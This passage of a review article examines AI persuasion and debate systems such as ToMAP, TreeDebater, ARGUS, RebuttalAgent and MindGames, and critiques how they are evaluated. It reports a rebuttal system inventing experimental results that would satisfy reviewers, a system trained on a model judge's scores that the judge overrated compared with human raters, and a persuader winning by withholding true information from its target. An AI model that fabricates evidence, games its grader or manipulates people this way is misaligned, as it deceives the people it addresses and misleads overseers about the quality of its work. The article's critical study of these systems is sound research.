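People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced words that were not in their post, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's wording. A persuader that learns from a model's reactions could therefore learn to repeat a person's wording when new words might persuade them better. The comparison with ToMAP is not exact. These models judged single replies, whereas ToMAP's persuadees took part in a conversation, and Chen and colleagues tested larger Qwen2.5 models than the one ToMAP trained against.

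Simulated persuadees can also respond to repeated assertion without any supporting argument. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested a persuader that only repeated in every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. This persuader ranked second of six, ahead of several leading language models, when the persuadee was an ordinary prompted model, but last when the simulated persuadee had an explicit network of related beliefs. They warn that training against an unrealistic simulator can favour the wrong strategies.

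They also recorded real people's beliefs after each message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their beliefs. The others changed theirs a good deal early on, then went partway back. ToMAP's gains, by contrast, grew steadily over ten turns, which may reflect how Qwen responds to a long conversation more than how a person would.

Part of any shift towards agreement may be compliance. Ayromlou and colleagues normally required their opponent to think of at least two flaws in the persuader's argument before it considered conceding. When they removed this requirement and a strict rule about when it could concede, the win rate of the persuader with general debating advice rose from 77.5 to 93.0 per cent, although its arguments were no better. ToMAP's persuadee starts out opposed but has no comparable rules. An agreeable persuadee would tend to raise every persuader's score, so this can't by itself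 explain ToMAP's lead over plain reinforcement learning. But the absolute figures are a poor guide to how a stubborn commuter would respond.

Persuadees with detailed personal histories are much harder to persuade. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) built 1,000 characters whose opinions come from particular experiences. In one example, two people both find camping exhausting, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first but wouldn't help the second. ToMAP would struggle here, because even a perfect estimate of how far each person agrees that camping is exhausting would not be enough to choose the right answer for each.

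When DeepSeek played the persuadees, the best of three methods succeeded with 37 per cent of these characters, compared with 89 to 100 per cent on three older benchmarks. The new benchmark also defines success more strictly, requiring explicit acceptance with no unmet conditions, so the characters' histories don't account for the whole difference.

The best method estimated the persuadee's stance and adjusted its arguments accordingly. Arguing directly, without this step, succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The method also kept a clear advantage on persuadees that were difficult to convince, which is encouraging for opponent modelling. However, the persuadees were language models. To test whether ToMAP's predictions help with people, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to ToMAP or to the persuader trained without predictions, and ask for their views before the conversation,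 straight after it and some weeks later.

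## How TreeDebater rehearses the other side's attacks

Competitive debaters try to persuade an audience, whereas the persuader in ToMAP's conversations tries to persuade its opponent. TreeDebater is built for competitive debate, so it predicts what the opponent will say but does not estimate the opponent's attitudes.

In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) modelled TreeDebater on the habits of experienced debaters, who list the attacks they expect and work out replies before a debate, then keep notes during it on which points each side has answered. TreeDebater uses language models for both jobs and stores the results as trees.

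### A timed debate before an audience

The format is a simplified Oxford-style debate, in which Pro argues for a motion and Con argues against it. Each side has four minutes for an opening speech, four for a rebuttal and two for a closing summary. Listeners vote before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

Suppose the public hearing on the driving charge followed these rules, with the official as Pro and the speaker from the motorists' association as Con. The official has four possible actions. He can propose a claim, for example, that the charge will cut traffic, and later reinforce it with figures from another city. He can attack one of the speaker's claims, such as the claim that drivers already pay enough tax. If the speaker has attacked his claim about traffic, he can rebut that attack. Four minutes is only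 about 520 words, so he can't do all of this properly.

TreeDebater uses its forecasts to choose claims and prepare replies, but it generally holds a reply until the opponent has made the attack. None of the four actions is a pre-emptive rebuttal. McGuire's results suggested that waiting may be only a small disadvantage when the format guarantees a turn to answer.

Real competitions are more complicated. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) presents a system for American school policy debate. It criticises earlier work for avoiding much of the strategy by using simplified debates aimed at a lay audience.

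### Project Debater and Agent4Debate

Debating systems prepared for the other side's claims before they had modern language models. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes Project Debater, which IBM began developing in 2012. Given a motion, it listed claims the opponent might make, known as leads. Some leads came from a search of about 400 million newspaper articles, some from a stock of general arguments that people had written or edited, and some from iDebate, a website of debate topics.

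When the opponent spoke, Project Debater transcribed the speech, checked which leads had come up, and used a response linked to each one. For example, many motions propose to ban something, and the opponent may object that a ban will create a black market. The general stock paired objections of this kind with counter-arguments. Rebuttals and the leads they answered made up about 14 per cent of the words in its speeches.

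This method looks one move ahead. It finds an answer to the black-market objection but doesn't predict the opponent's reply. Slonim and colleagues thought that game-solving methods couldn't be applied to debate because nobody could list all the possible moves or encode the state of play. According to Nature Asia, Project Debater had not yet won a debate when their paper appeared.

In its tests, TreeDebater competes against Agent4Debate, which first appeared in 2024. Agent4Debate divides the work among four language-model agents (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*). A Searcher collects evidence, an Analyzer plans the speech, a Writer drafts it and a Reviewer asks for changes. In the rebuttal stage, the Analyzer works from what the opponent has already said, so the system plans its replies without forecasting attacks.

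Agent4Debate is a respectable opponent. In 30 debates in Chinese against experienced human debaters, human judges gave it an average of 1.78 points out of 3 and the humans 1.22. Zhang and colleagues also had the full system debate versions of itself with one agent missing, scored by an automatic judge. It beat the version without the Searcher by 2.12 points to 0.88, and the version without the Analyzer by 1.76 to 1.24. The Searcher's evidence seems to have mattered more than the Analyzer's planning, and TreeDebater's rehearsal also collects evidence.

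### Growing a tree of attacks and replies

TreeDebater builds a rehearsal tree for each claim it might use. In an example from Wang and colleagues' conference slides, the Pro side wants to ban school uniforms and considers the claim that they are expensive. The language model writes counterarguments below this claim: other clothes can cost more, and uniforms are already free of sales tax. It then writes replies below a counterargument, for example that a uniform is an extra cost because pupils need other clothes anyway. The model keeps adding levels until the tree reaches a set depth, and a search engine supplies evidence for each argument.

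The sides alternate by level, so every argument is on the same side as the one two levels above it. Each argument therefore gets an attack score, which measures how much it damages the argument directly above, and a support score, which measures how much it helps the argument two levels above.

The scores come from two small language models, each with three billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained them on Kialo, a debating website where users had rated arguments as impactful, moderately impactful or not impactful. The models chose the right category for 67 per cent of supporting arguments and 72 per cent of attacks. They score each argument in relation to the one it supports or attacks, with no information about the audience, so an attack that would worry shopkeepers more than cyclists gets the same score for both.

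TreeDebater also builds trees for claims that the other side might propose, which gives it attacks to use as well as replies. It does all this before the debate, and its predictions, like ToMAP's list of counterclaims, depend on the topic and are the same for every opponent.

### Scoring a claim by its worst case

A claim that sounds good may have a devastating answer. To allow for this, TreeDebater gives each argument *x* a strength score, *f*, which depends on how many further moves, *k*, the system considers. With no further moves, *f*₀ is the argument's own score:

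- for a main claim, its support score for the side's position
- for a direct attack on a main claim, its attack score
- for anything deeper, the average of its attack and support scores

Looking *k* moves ahead, the system subtracts part of the strength of the best answer:

f_k(x) = f₀(x) − γ × max f_{k−1}(child)

The children are the arguments made in reply to *x*, and "max" takes the strongest of them. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later moves because a speaker may not make them.

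Suppose the official's claim that the charge will cut traffic is worth 0.8, and *γ* is 0.5. The speaker has two possible attacks. The first, worth 0.6, is that drivers will switch to residential streets. The official can reply that the city will close those streets to through traffic, which is worth 0.5. The second attack, worth 0.4, is that traffic is already falling without a charge, and the official has no reply to it.

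Looking one move ahead, the point about residential streets is the greater threat:

0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

Looking two moves ahead, the system first takes the official's reply into account:

0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

The attack about falling traffic has no reply, so it stays at 0.4 and becomes the greater threat. The claim's score is now

0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

The official should spend his remaining preparation time on the falling traffic, because a better reply about residential streets wouldn't raise the score. Papernotes' *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, an online summary of the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives *γ* as 0.8. That would lower the claim's two-step score to 0.48, but the unanswered attack would still be the greater threat.

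The number of moves, *k*, depends on how many speeches remain, not counting the closing summaries. When Pro opens, Con's opening and both rebuttals are still to come, so *k* is 3. For the final rebuttal, *k* is 0. The speaker's point about residential streets would be worth 0.35 if the official could still answer it, but its full 0.6 in the last rebuttal.

Like minimax in chess, the formula assumes that the opponent will always find the best move. If the motorists' association never thinks of the point about falling traffic, the official has prepared for an attack that is never made, though a cautious debater may accept some wasted preparation.

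The formula counts only the strongest attack, so a claim with one attack worth 0.4 scores the same as a claim with ten such attacks. This is reasonable if the opponent has time for only one point, but not if she can make several. A weak attack with an excellent reply can also raise a claim above its own value. If the only attack on the official's claim were worth 0.2 and his reply 0.9, the attack's strength would be 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, and the claim would score 0.925 instead of 0.8. A sensible opponent would leave that attack out, but the formula doesn't allow for that. Hadoux and colleagues' belief formula had a similar fault.

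The scoring models also make errors, and when a system picks the highest of several uncertain scores, that score tends to be too high. TreeDebater may therefore decide whether to use a claim based on a harmless attack that the model has overrated.

### Following the debate and finding a reply

The numbers help determine the speech, but a language model makes the final selection from the candidate claims and their trees, usually picking three claims that differ clearly from each other.

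Once the debate starts, TreeDebater keeps two debate flow trees, one for each side's claims. After every speech, a language model extracts what the speaker did, which claim it concerned and what evidence they gave. If the motorists' speaker says drivers will use residential streets, the system marks the claim about traffic as attacked and adds her point below it. It also counts how often the speakers have returned to each claim, to help judge its importance.

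The flow trees supply the possible actions for the next speech. The official could rebut the point about residential streets, attack one of the speaker's other claims, or return to a claim of his own that she has ignored. For each action, TreeDebater searches the rehearsal trees for a claim similar in meaning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It looks for a match on its own side to reinforce a claim, and on the other side for a rebuttal or an attack, in which case it takes the answers stored below the match. Searching one side at a time should reduce the confusion between support and attack that Sparacino and colleagues found in text encoders.

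The writing model then gets the actions, their importance, the prepared arguments and the strength scores, and divides the word limit among the actions. If the speaker raises a point that isn't in any tree, the search finds nothing, but the writing model can still reply. This makes TreeDebater less brittle than the student-fees chatbot, which has a fixed menu.

Two other components help revise each draft but don't predict the opponent. In the first, another language model plays the audience and comments on the draft's clarity, evidence and emotional appeal, using a similar human debate from a collection of 122 as a reference. In one case, it suggested adding statistics and a short anecdote to a speech on rationing health care. The second is a timer that converts the draft to audio, measures its length and has the writer revise it until it fits the time limit.

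### What listeners thought

Wang and colleagues recruited 212 people to listen to debates between TreeDebater and Agent4Debate. Both systems ran on the same language model, either Gemini-2.0-flash or DeepSeek-V3, both now old models. The full debates covered four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek. The systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides, and three people judged each debate. Speeches were scored from 1 to 5.

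| Result in full debates | Agent4Debate, Gemini | TreeDebater, Gemini | Agent4Debate, DeepSeek | TreeDebater, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that moved towards it | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Opening | 2.96 | 3.60 | 3.73 | 3.87 |
| Rebuttal | 2.92 | 3.58 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Closing | 2.98 | 3.54 | 3.57 | 3.38 |

With three votes per debate, the Gemini result is about 11 votes to 3, out of 24, and the DeepSeek result is about 17 to 13, out of 42. The 10 per cent improvement that Wang and colleagues report in their revised abstract is the DeepSeek difference, which comes from about four listeners. With DeepSeek, Agent4Debate also scored higher on rebuttals, the stage where prepared replies should help most.

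The motion itself had a large influence. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system argued for it. The starting vote can also give one side more room to gain. Before Project Debater's best-known debate, about subsidising preschools, 79 per cent of the audience already agreed with its side, so it could win over at most 21 per cent, while its human opponent could win over 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by swapping sides and keeping only the 13 least polarised of 52 motions. But if listeners vote largely on what they already believe, predicting the opponent's moves misses much of what decides the result.

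In a second, more closely controlled test, TreeDebater and Agent4Debate each wrote the next speech for the same side of the same unfinished debate, and listeners compared the two versions. With Gemini, TreeDebater won 27 comparisons, tied 16 and lost 17, and its average score was 3.69, compared with 3.54 for Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, it won 33, tied 20 and lost 13, and the average scores were 4.01 and 3.47. If the systems were equally good and the judgments independent, a split as uneven as 27 to 17 would happen about one time in six, but one as uneven as 33 to 13 would happen less than one time in a hundred. So the DeepSeek result is good evidence that listeners preferred TreeDebater's speeches.

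Some of this preference may be due to the time limit. Agent4Debate's closing speeches fitted the two-minute limit only 13.5 per cent of the time with Gemini and 5.8 per cent with DeepSeek, whereas TreeDebater's always did. Wang and colleagues cut off anything that ran over, so listeners usually heard Agent4Debate's closings without their endings. One complained that such a speech didn't "feel really closing". But in full debates with DeepSeek, listeners scored Agent4Debate's closings higher than TreeDebater's, so the cuts can't have been the only influence on the scores.

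Rebutting too much can also put people off. One listener who preferred Agent4Debate's speech described TreeDebater's as "Picking apart every detail of the other side's argument", and another listener called a TreeDebater speech "too mean".

### How much the rehearsal contributes

More than half of the candidate actions had a match in the rehearsal trees. This is useful evidence that a language model can predict much of a debate from the motion alone, but the figure covers all four types of action, and only attacks and rebuttals test whether TreeDebater predicted what the opponent would say. When it proposes or reinforces a main claim, the claim matches because TreeDebater chose it from the trees. The trees built for one side also often contained the main claims that the other side later proposed, which suggests that opening claims are easy to predict.

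In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues removed the trees to see how TreeDebater's choice of actions changed, but they did not measure the effect on persuasion, so the test doesn't show whether anticipating a point helps persuade anyone. The full system mixed attacks and rebuttals with reminders of its own earlier claims, much as human experts do, while Agent4Debate mostly answered the latest speech. TreeDebater's actions became less varied without the flow tree, which tracks the debate so far, so this benefit comes from remembering the debate rather than predicting it.

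The conference version does include a test of persuasion, according to Papernotes, with these scores:

| Version | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TreeDebater | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| No rehearsal tree | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Neither tree | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

Removing the rehearsal tree lowered the score at every stage, most of all in the opening, where TreeDebater chooses its main claims. This is the most direct evidence that rehearsal makes the speeches more persuasive, but it is weak. Papernotes gives no sample size, and every score is a multiple of 0.25, as an average of four ratings would be. If there were only four, one listener changing a rating by one point could account for the whole drop in the rebuttal.

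Without the rehearsal tree, TreeDebater loses its forecast of attacks, the strength scores and the evidence stored with each argument. The loss of evidence alone might explain TreeDebater's lower scores without the tree, since Agent4Debate did much worse without its Searcher. Shuffling the strength scores while keeping the arguments and evidence would show whether looking ahead helps, just as random attitudes helped to separate the parts of ToMAP.

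It is also unclear how well the rehearsal works against other opponents. The strength score is meant to identify claims that survive attack, but TreeDebater always faced Agent4Debate in these tests, and both ran on the same language model. This may make the objections unusually easy to predict, as with ToMAP and the Qwen persuadees. A human debater might make an attack that the shared model would not generate.

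## How ARGUS and RebuttalAgent answer predicted objections in writing

Readers of a leaflet can't interrupt, so its writer has to guess their objections. A wrong guess can leave a reader's real objection unanswered. Weston's experiment suggests it can also put her off by raising an objection she had never considered.

ARGUS, which appeared in August 2026, writes single texts of this kind. RebuttalAgent, from January 2026, writes replies to the reviewers of academic papers. The reviewers have already stated their objections, so it only has to infer the concern behind each one.

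### How ARGUS models its readers

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that takes a claim and a side, for or against, and writes a persuasive article. Unlike ToMAP, the system needs no training of its own. It uses only a series of prompts to an existing language model.

The model first decides whether to search the web, then lists the claims in the text it is answering. If that text is a full argument, the model also looks for unstated assumptions and gaps in the reasoning.

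Next it describes the audience. The prompt gives the audience's side, always the opposite of the writer's, and asks for up to five positions such readers hold, with the belief or motive behind each. It also asks what the readers value and how the argument could fit those values.

In one of Hu's examples, ARGUS has to argue against the claim that hate speech is free speech. It predicts that readers will say any definition of hate speech is subjective and lets the powerful silence the unpopular. It attributes this objection to a fear of politically motivated enforcement. Because these readers value free expression, it suggests arguing that hate speech silences minorities.

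Unlike ToMAP, which estimates how firmly a persuadee holds an objection but not why, ARGUS gives a reason for each position. It doesn't estimate how strongly readers hold the position or how many of them do. When the input is a short claim, the model has only the topic and the side, so it can't tell one opponent from another. Posts from Change My View contain a person's own reasons, so ARGUS can find many of the objections in the text instead of predicting them.

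### From a predicted objection to a finished paragraph

ARGUS then plans two to four subtopics. Each has its main points, the counterargument readers are most likely to raise, and a main method of persuasion: reasoning, emotion, credibility or evidence. The model runs a separate web search for each subtopic that needs evidence. It also scores its own plan and revises it if the score is too low.

In Hu's worked example, the task is to support the claim "Autonomous cars have safety algorithms". ARGUS predicts three beliefs among sceptical readers: that "safety algorithm" is a marketing phrase, that algorithms can't replace human judgement in new or ethically difficult situations, and that nobody has tested the safety claims openly enough.

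The plan first defines a safety algorithm, because test results won't impress a reader who thinks the term is empty. It then covers real systems, independent tests and concessions about how the systems can fail, and ends with transparency and oversight. The finished article defines a safety algorithm as software that detects danger and reduces harm. It adds, "These are not marketing phrases", and gives examples such as automatic emergency braking.

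This is a clearer case of pre-emptive rebuttal than the example Han and colleagues give for ToMAP, because no reader has yet made the accusation. But the definition also makes the claim very easy to defend. A reader could accept that the cars have such software and still doubt that it makes them safe. The rebuttal also introduces the accusation to readers who had never thought of "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase.

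ARGUS uses another prompt to score the first draft for persuasiveness, coherence, accuracy, fit with the readers' values and balance between methods of persuasion. If the overall score is too low, it revises the weakest aspects, for up to two rounds, and keeps the highest-scoring version. On Change My View posts, this raised the average score from 3.49 to 3.96 out of 5. Keeping the highest-scoring version would raise the average somewhat even if the revisions didn't improve the articles, because the scores vary randomly.

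### Simulated sceptics and student readers

Hu compared ARGUS with four simpler methods: a single prompt, a plan followed by an article, repeated self-criticism, and a debate between two agents followed by a summary. The test used 30 inputs from each of three collections, with three language models as writers. GPT-5.4 was the judge, and ARGUS came first in its head-to-head ratings for every model and collection.

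In a separate test, GPT-5.4 played a sceptical reader and rated how much each article had changed its position, from 1 (no change) to 10 (fully persuaded).

| Writing model | ARGUS | Next best method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.88 | 7.46 | 7.41 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.52 | 5.80 | 5.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.75 | 7.55 | 7.35 |

The advantage is consistent but fairly small. The choice of writing model mattered more, since a single prompt to DeepSeek scored 0.89 points higher than ARGUS with Qwen. The sceptic also seemed too easy to persuade. With two of the three models, an article written from one plain prompt moved it past 7, and real opponents probably wouldn't move that far after reading one article.

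Hu also asked three computer and data science students to rank articles that the five methods had produced with GPT-5-mini on 30 propositions. ARGUS had the best average rank and the most first places, but the students often disagreed. Their agreement score (Kendall's tau) was 0.242. Ignoring ties, this means two students put a pair of articles in the same order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

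The students were also instructed to consider whether an article used devices such as concrete examples and quantitative evidence. ARGUS searches the web for such evidence, so this criterion may have contributed to its lead whether or not it modelled its readers accurately. The students did not report their views before and after reading, so the ranking shows which article seemed most persuasive to them, not which one changed their minds.

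### What the audience model contributes

Hu removed the audience model, the planner and the refinement loop in turn, and had GPT-5.4 compare the resulting articles. Every removal made the articles worse. Removing the refinement loop hurt them most, followed by removing the planner and then the audience model. Hu concludes that a detailed audience profile helps only marginally without a plan for using it.

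The refinement loop had an unfair advantage in this test because it revises drafts using almost the same criteria as the judge. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pre-emptive rebuttal. When the audience model is removed, the planner is presumably still prompted for a likely counterargument to each subtopic. Removing the planner takes away those counterarguments, but also the article's structure and the evidence for each part. Leaving out only the anticipated counterarguments would show more directly whether answering them helps.

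Hu admits that the audience model is "plausible" but not verified, since a language model produces it and may not capture what real readers think. The simulated sceptic can't verify it either, because it is another language model told to take the opposite view and may well produce the same standard objections that ARGUS has already answered. A direct check would be to ask real opponents for their reasons and count how many appear in the profile.

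### How RebuttalAgent reads a reviewer

At many computer science conferences, reviewers criticise a paper and the authors can reply before the final decision. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, a system built to draft these replies. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) presents a different system with the same name.

RebuttalAgent answers one comment at a time. It first uses the whole review to profile the reviewer's likely recommendation, attitude, main concern and knowledge of the subject. Then it classifies the comment by topic and seriousness.

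In an example from the prompt, a reviewer calls a method a small improvement on earlier work, complains about a missing comparison with a standard neural network, and finds a figure hard to read. The profile describes a sceptical expert who will probably reject the paper and cares most about the experiments. It rates the missing comparison as a major problem and the figure as a minor one.

Much of this profile summarises what the reviewer wrote. For example, the prompt includes an instruction to use the reviewer's rating if the review gives one. The model has to infer more when it estimates the reviewer's expertise or works out what the reviewer wants from a vague question.

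The model then writes a numbered strategy, followed by the reply. For evidence, it receives the paragraphs of the paper closest in meaning to the comment.

One reviewer asked how a paper defined its "canonical space", a reference space for representing a moving object, and whether the choice affected performance. The original language model explained the definition and said in general terms that the choice mattered. He et al. explain that the reviewer was fundamentally asking for experimental evidence, and RebuttalAgent's reply reported "additional experiments" comparing two ways of choosing points in the space.

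But RebuttalAgent can't run experiments. To stop it from inventing results, He and colleagues excluded comments that demand new experiments from its training data, and they warn authors to check what it writes. A good guess about a reader's concern can make a reply less honest, because the model can identify the evidence that would satisfy the reviewer and then invent it.

### Training a model to grade its own replies

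RebuttalAgent's training dataset, RebuttalBench, is based on real reviews and authors' replies. He and colleagues selected about 70,000 review comments and had several language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, write a reviewer analysis, a strategy and a new reply for each. These models were given the authors' original reply, which RebuttalAgent doesn't have when it works on a new paper.

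Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, was first trained to imitate these examples, then trained further with reinforcement learning. For each comment, the model generated five answers, and a copy of the model from the first stage graded them. The quality of the analysis and strategy, the quality of the reply and its originality each counted for 30 per cent of the reward, and correct formatting counted for 10 per cent. Without the originality score, the model tended to produce numbered lists of promised revisions in stock phrases.

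Unlike ToMAP's reward, this one depends on how a grader rates the reply, not on whether a real or simulated reviewer changes their mind. The training therefore teaches the model to write replies that the grader rates highly, which may or may not persuade the person who made the comment.

### Four judges of the same system

For the main evaluation, He and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B, called Rebuttal-RM, to score replies from 0 to 10 for attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. People scored the human replies in its training data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those written by models. Rebuttal-RM's average consistency score with a set of human ratings was 0.812, compared with 0.745 for GPT-4.1.

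GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also judged the replies, and three researchers with reviewing experience rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system wrote them. The table compares RebuttalAgent with its original model and OpenAI's o3.

| Judge | Original Qwen3-8B | o3 | RebuttalAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal-RM | 7.96 | 9.21 | 9.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90 | 9.10 | 9.27 |
| GPT-5 | 6.02 | 8.64 | 7.83 |
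| Human researchers | 8.50 | 9.26 | 9.57 |

By all four judges' scores, training made RebuttalAgent clearly better than the original model. But its lead over o3 depends on the judge. When GPT-5 was the judge, o3 scored well ahead, especially on persuasiveness, where it averaged about 8.0 and RebuttalAgent about 6.5.

The human ratings are the best evidence for RebuttalAgent, and the raters agreed closely with each other. However, the raters had not written the review comments themselves, and they judged the quality of the replies, not whether a reviewer would raise a paper's score. A reply will also seem more persuasive to a rater who mistakes invented experiments for real ones.

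Another result shows the risk of training on a model judge's scores. When Rebuttal-RM supplied the rewards, it scored the resulting system at 9.45, slightly higher than the standard RebuttalAgent, but human raters gave that system 8.96, compared with 9.57 for the standard version. Rebuttal-RM had matched human ratings well on ordinary replies, but it was a poor guide to the quality of replies from a system trained on its scores.

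Removing the reviewer profile from the training data lowered Rebuttal-RM's score from 9.42 to 9.04, which is some evidence that the profile itself helps. But a version without "thinking" scored 9.37. Elsewhere the paper uses "thinking" to mean the profile and the strategy together. If it means that here too, removing both lowered the score less than removing the profile alone.

A cleaner test gave RebuttalAgent's analysis and strategy to other models, which then wrote the replies.

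| Writing model | No help | Reviewer analysis | Strategy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.31 | 7.70 | 7.88 | 7.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.96 | 7.10 | 7.80 | 7.76 |

The analysis helped a little, but the strategy helped more, and adding the analysis to the strategy made almost no difference. RebuttalAgent writes the strategy after the analysis, so the strategy may already contain whatever was useful in the analysis. Still, the result resembles Hu's finding that a profile of the reader has limited use until something turns it into a plan.

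### Using records of earlier conversations

ARGUS and RebuttalAgent build their profiles from the input text and what a language model has already learned. The system that Ma and colleagues introduced in May 2026 also looks up similar past conversations. It argues in dialogue instead of writing a single text, but it addresses the same problem of inferring what someone thinks from what they say.

It uses this knowledge in two ways. Implicit knowledge enters as numbers. Suppose the resident says she isn't sure the driving charge would help. The language model gives a probability of 0.3 that she is unwilling to support it and 0.6 that she is hesitant. Of the five most similar past conversations, four involved an unwilling person and one a hesitant person. With equal weight on the model and the records, the estimates become:

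unwilling = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

hesitant = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The system classifies her attitude as unwilling. To predict the beliefs behind it, the system uses explicit knowledge by adding similar conversations to the prompt as examples. It then combines probabilities again to choose a strategy, such as giving an example or asking what worries her.

With this method, Qwen3-8B identified the persuadee's willingness in 72.8 per cent of cases, up from 50.4 per cent and slightly above GPT-5's 71.6 per cent. Its score for identifying beliefs, which GPT-5 graded, rose from 38.6 to 54.6 per cent.

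Some of this improvement may come from learning the annotators' rules. In one case, a man says he isn't sure how relevant online privacy is to a job he wants. The annotators labelled him unwilling to study it, because their rules count a first reply that expresses only doubts as unwilling. GPT-5 called him hesitant, which seems reasonable. The annotators labelled the past conversations by the same rules, so those conversations help the system predict the label even when it is debatable.

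Six volunteers also talked with the system and with GPT-5. Graduate students judged the system more persuasive in 43 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5 in 26 per cent. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step first, the figures were 43 and 36 per cent. The students rated the systems' messages, so the result doesn't show how much the volunteers' views changed.

### Can a language model stand in for a reader?

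A model judge that is too easily persuaded may still rank the methods correctly, but one that favours certain kinds of writing may rank them incorrectly.

Chen and colleagues found both problems when they compared models with real Change My View users. All eight models accepted arguments more readily when they played the person who wrote the post than when they predicted that person's reaction as an observer. Hu's sceptic also plays a role, which may partly explain its high scores.

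The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Replies that relied only on emotion succeeded with people 42 per cent of the time and with the models 24 per cent, although there were only about 60 such replies. Hu found that articles answering Change My View posts scored lower for persuasion when they used more emotion and higher when they appealed more to credibility. This pattern may reflect GPT-5.4 more than the forum's users.

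Using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem. Hu chose a judge that had not written any of the articles, but Chen and colleagues found that models agree with each other much more than they agree with people.

There is also evidence in favour of model judges. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge's scores distinguished well between responses that had changed a Change My View user's mind and those that had not. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the *Ψ-Bench* result measures whether successful responses tend to get higher scores, while Chen and colleagues asked models for a yes or no. A model that ranked responses well would still do badly on yes-or-no questions if its threshold for "yes" were too high or too low.

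*DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another system for answering reviewers. It considers whether to correct a misunderstanding or defend the paper's choices, and picks the answer that the paper best supports, without building a profile of the reviewer. GPT-4o preferred its replies to those by the papers' own authors in 51 to 76 per cent of comparisons, depending on the writing model, though a preferred reply wouldn't necessarily change a verdict. In a small check, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three experts 78 per cent of the time.

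The same study used a second judge, trained to predict the score a reviewer would give a paper after reading the reply. Its predictions averaged 5.72 with the authors' replies and between 5.68 and 5.88 with the system's. By that estimate, replacing the authors' replies with the system's, which GPT-4o often rated better, would have made almost no difference to the reviewers' scores.

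## Whether models infer what an opponent thinks

ARGUS uses a language model to guess what its readers believe, while ToMAP uses a separately trained component. Some recent experiments test whether a language model can infer the other side's views on its own. In some games the persuader is told what the other side thinks, and in others it has to find out.

### Three proposals and nine facts

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the reader has to say where she will look. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that the reader can answer with a rule of thumb, that people usually look for things where they last saw them. The reader also never has to change what Sally believes. Their game, MindGames, measures what they call planning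 theory of mind, the ability to work out what another party would have to believe to act as one wants, and then to bring that belief about.

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on three things. If the topic is AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows how each proposal affects each thing, nine facts in all, and has to win support for one particular proposal. The target starts with only five of these facts, and it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

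The facts and preferences in each game rule out simple tactics. At first, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learned all four missing facts, it would switch to another proposal that the persuader doesn't want. The target will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and not the other two.

In an example from the second MindGames paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes fast development, so the persuader tells it that A will speed up development. The persuader adds that C will reduce safety and control, which counts against C, and the target switches to A. But if the persuader also mentions that B would increase both speed and public trust, the target will choose B, because it likes both. To win, the persuader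 has to withhold this true information about B, even though the target would want it.

In the first experiment, the target is a computer program that adds up the effects it has information about and picks the best proposal. It reveals its information and preferences only when asked. It accepts every fact it receives and ignores everything else, including appeals to emotion or authority. If two proposals tie, it keeps whichever it preferred before.

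A persuader could occasionally win by luck. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest when the persuader reveals six facts, at about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5 per cent. If it reveals fewer, it will probably miss a necessary fact, and if it reveals more, it will probably include a harmful one.

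### Using beliefs and finding them out

The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the revealed condition, but has to ask in the hidden condition. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, won 65 per cent of its games in the revealed condition and 6 per cent in the hidden one. The 124 human participants won 22 and 29 per cent respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. So o3 was far better than people at choosing facts for a target whose views it could see, but it did no better than chance when it had to discover those views.

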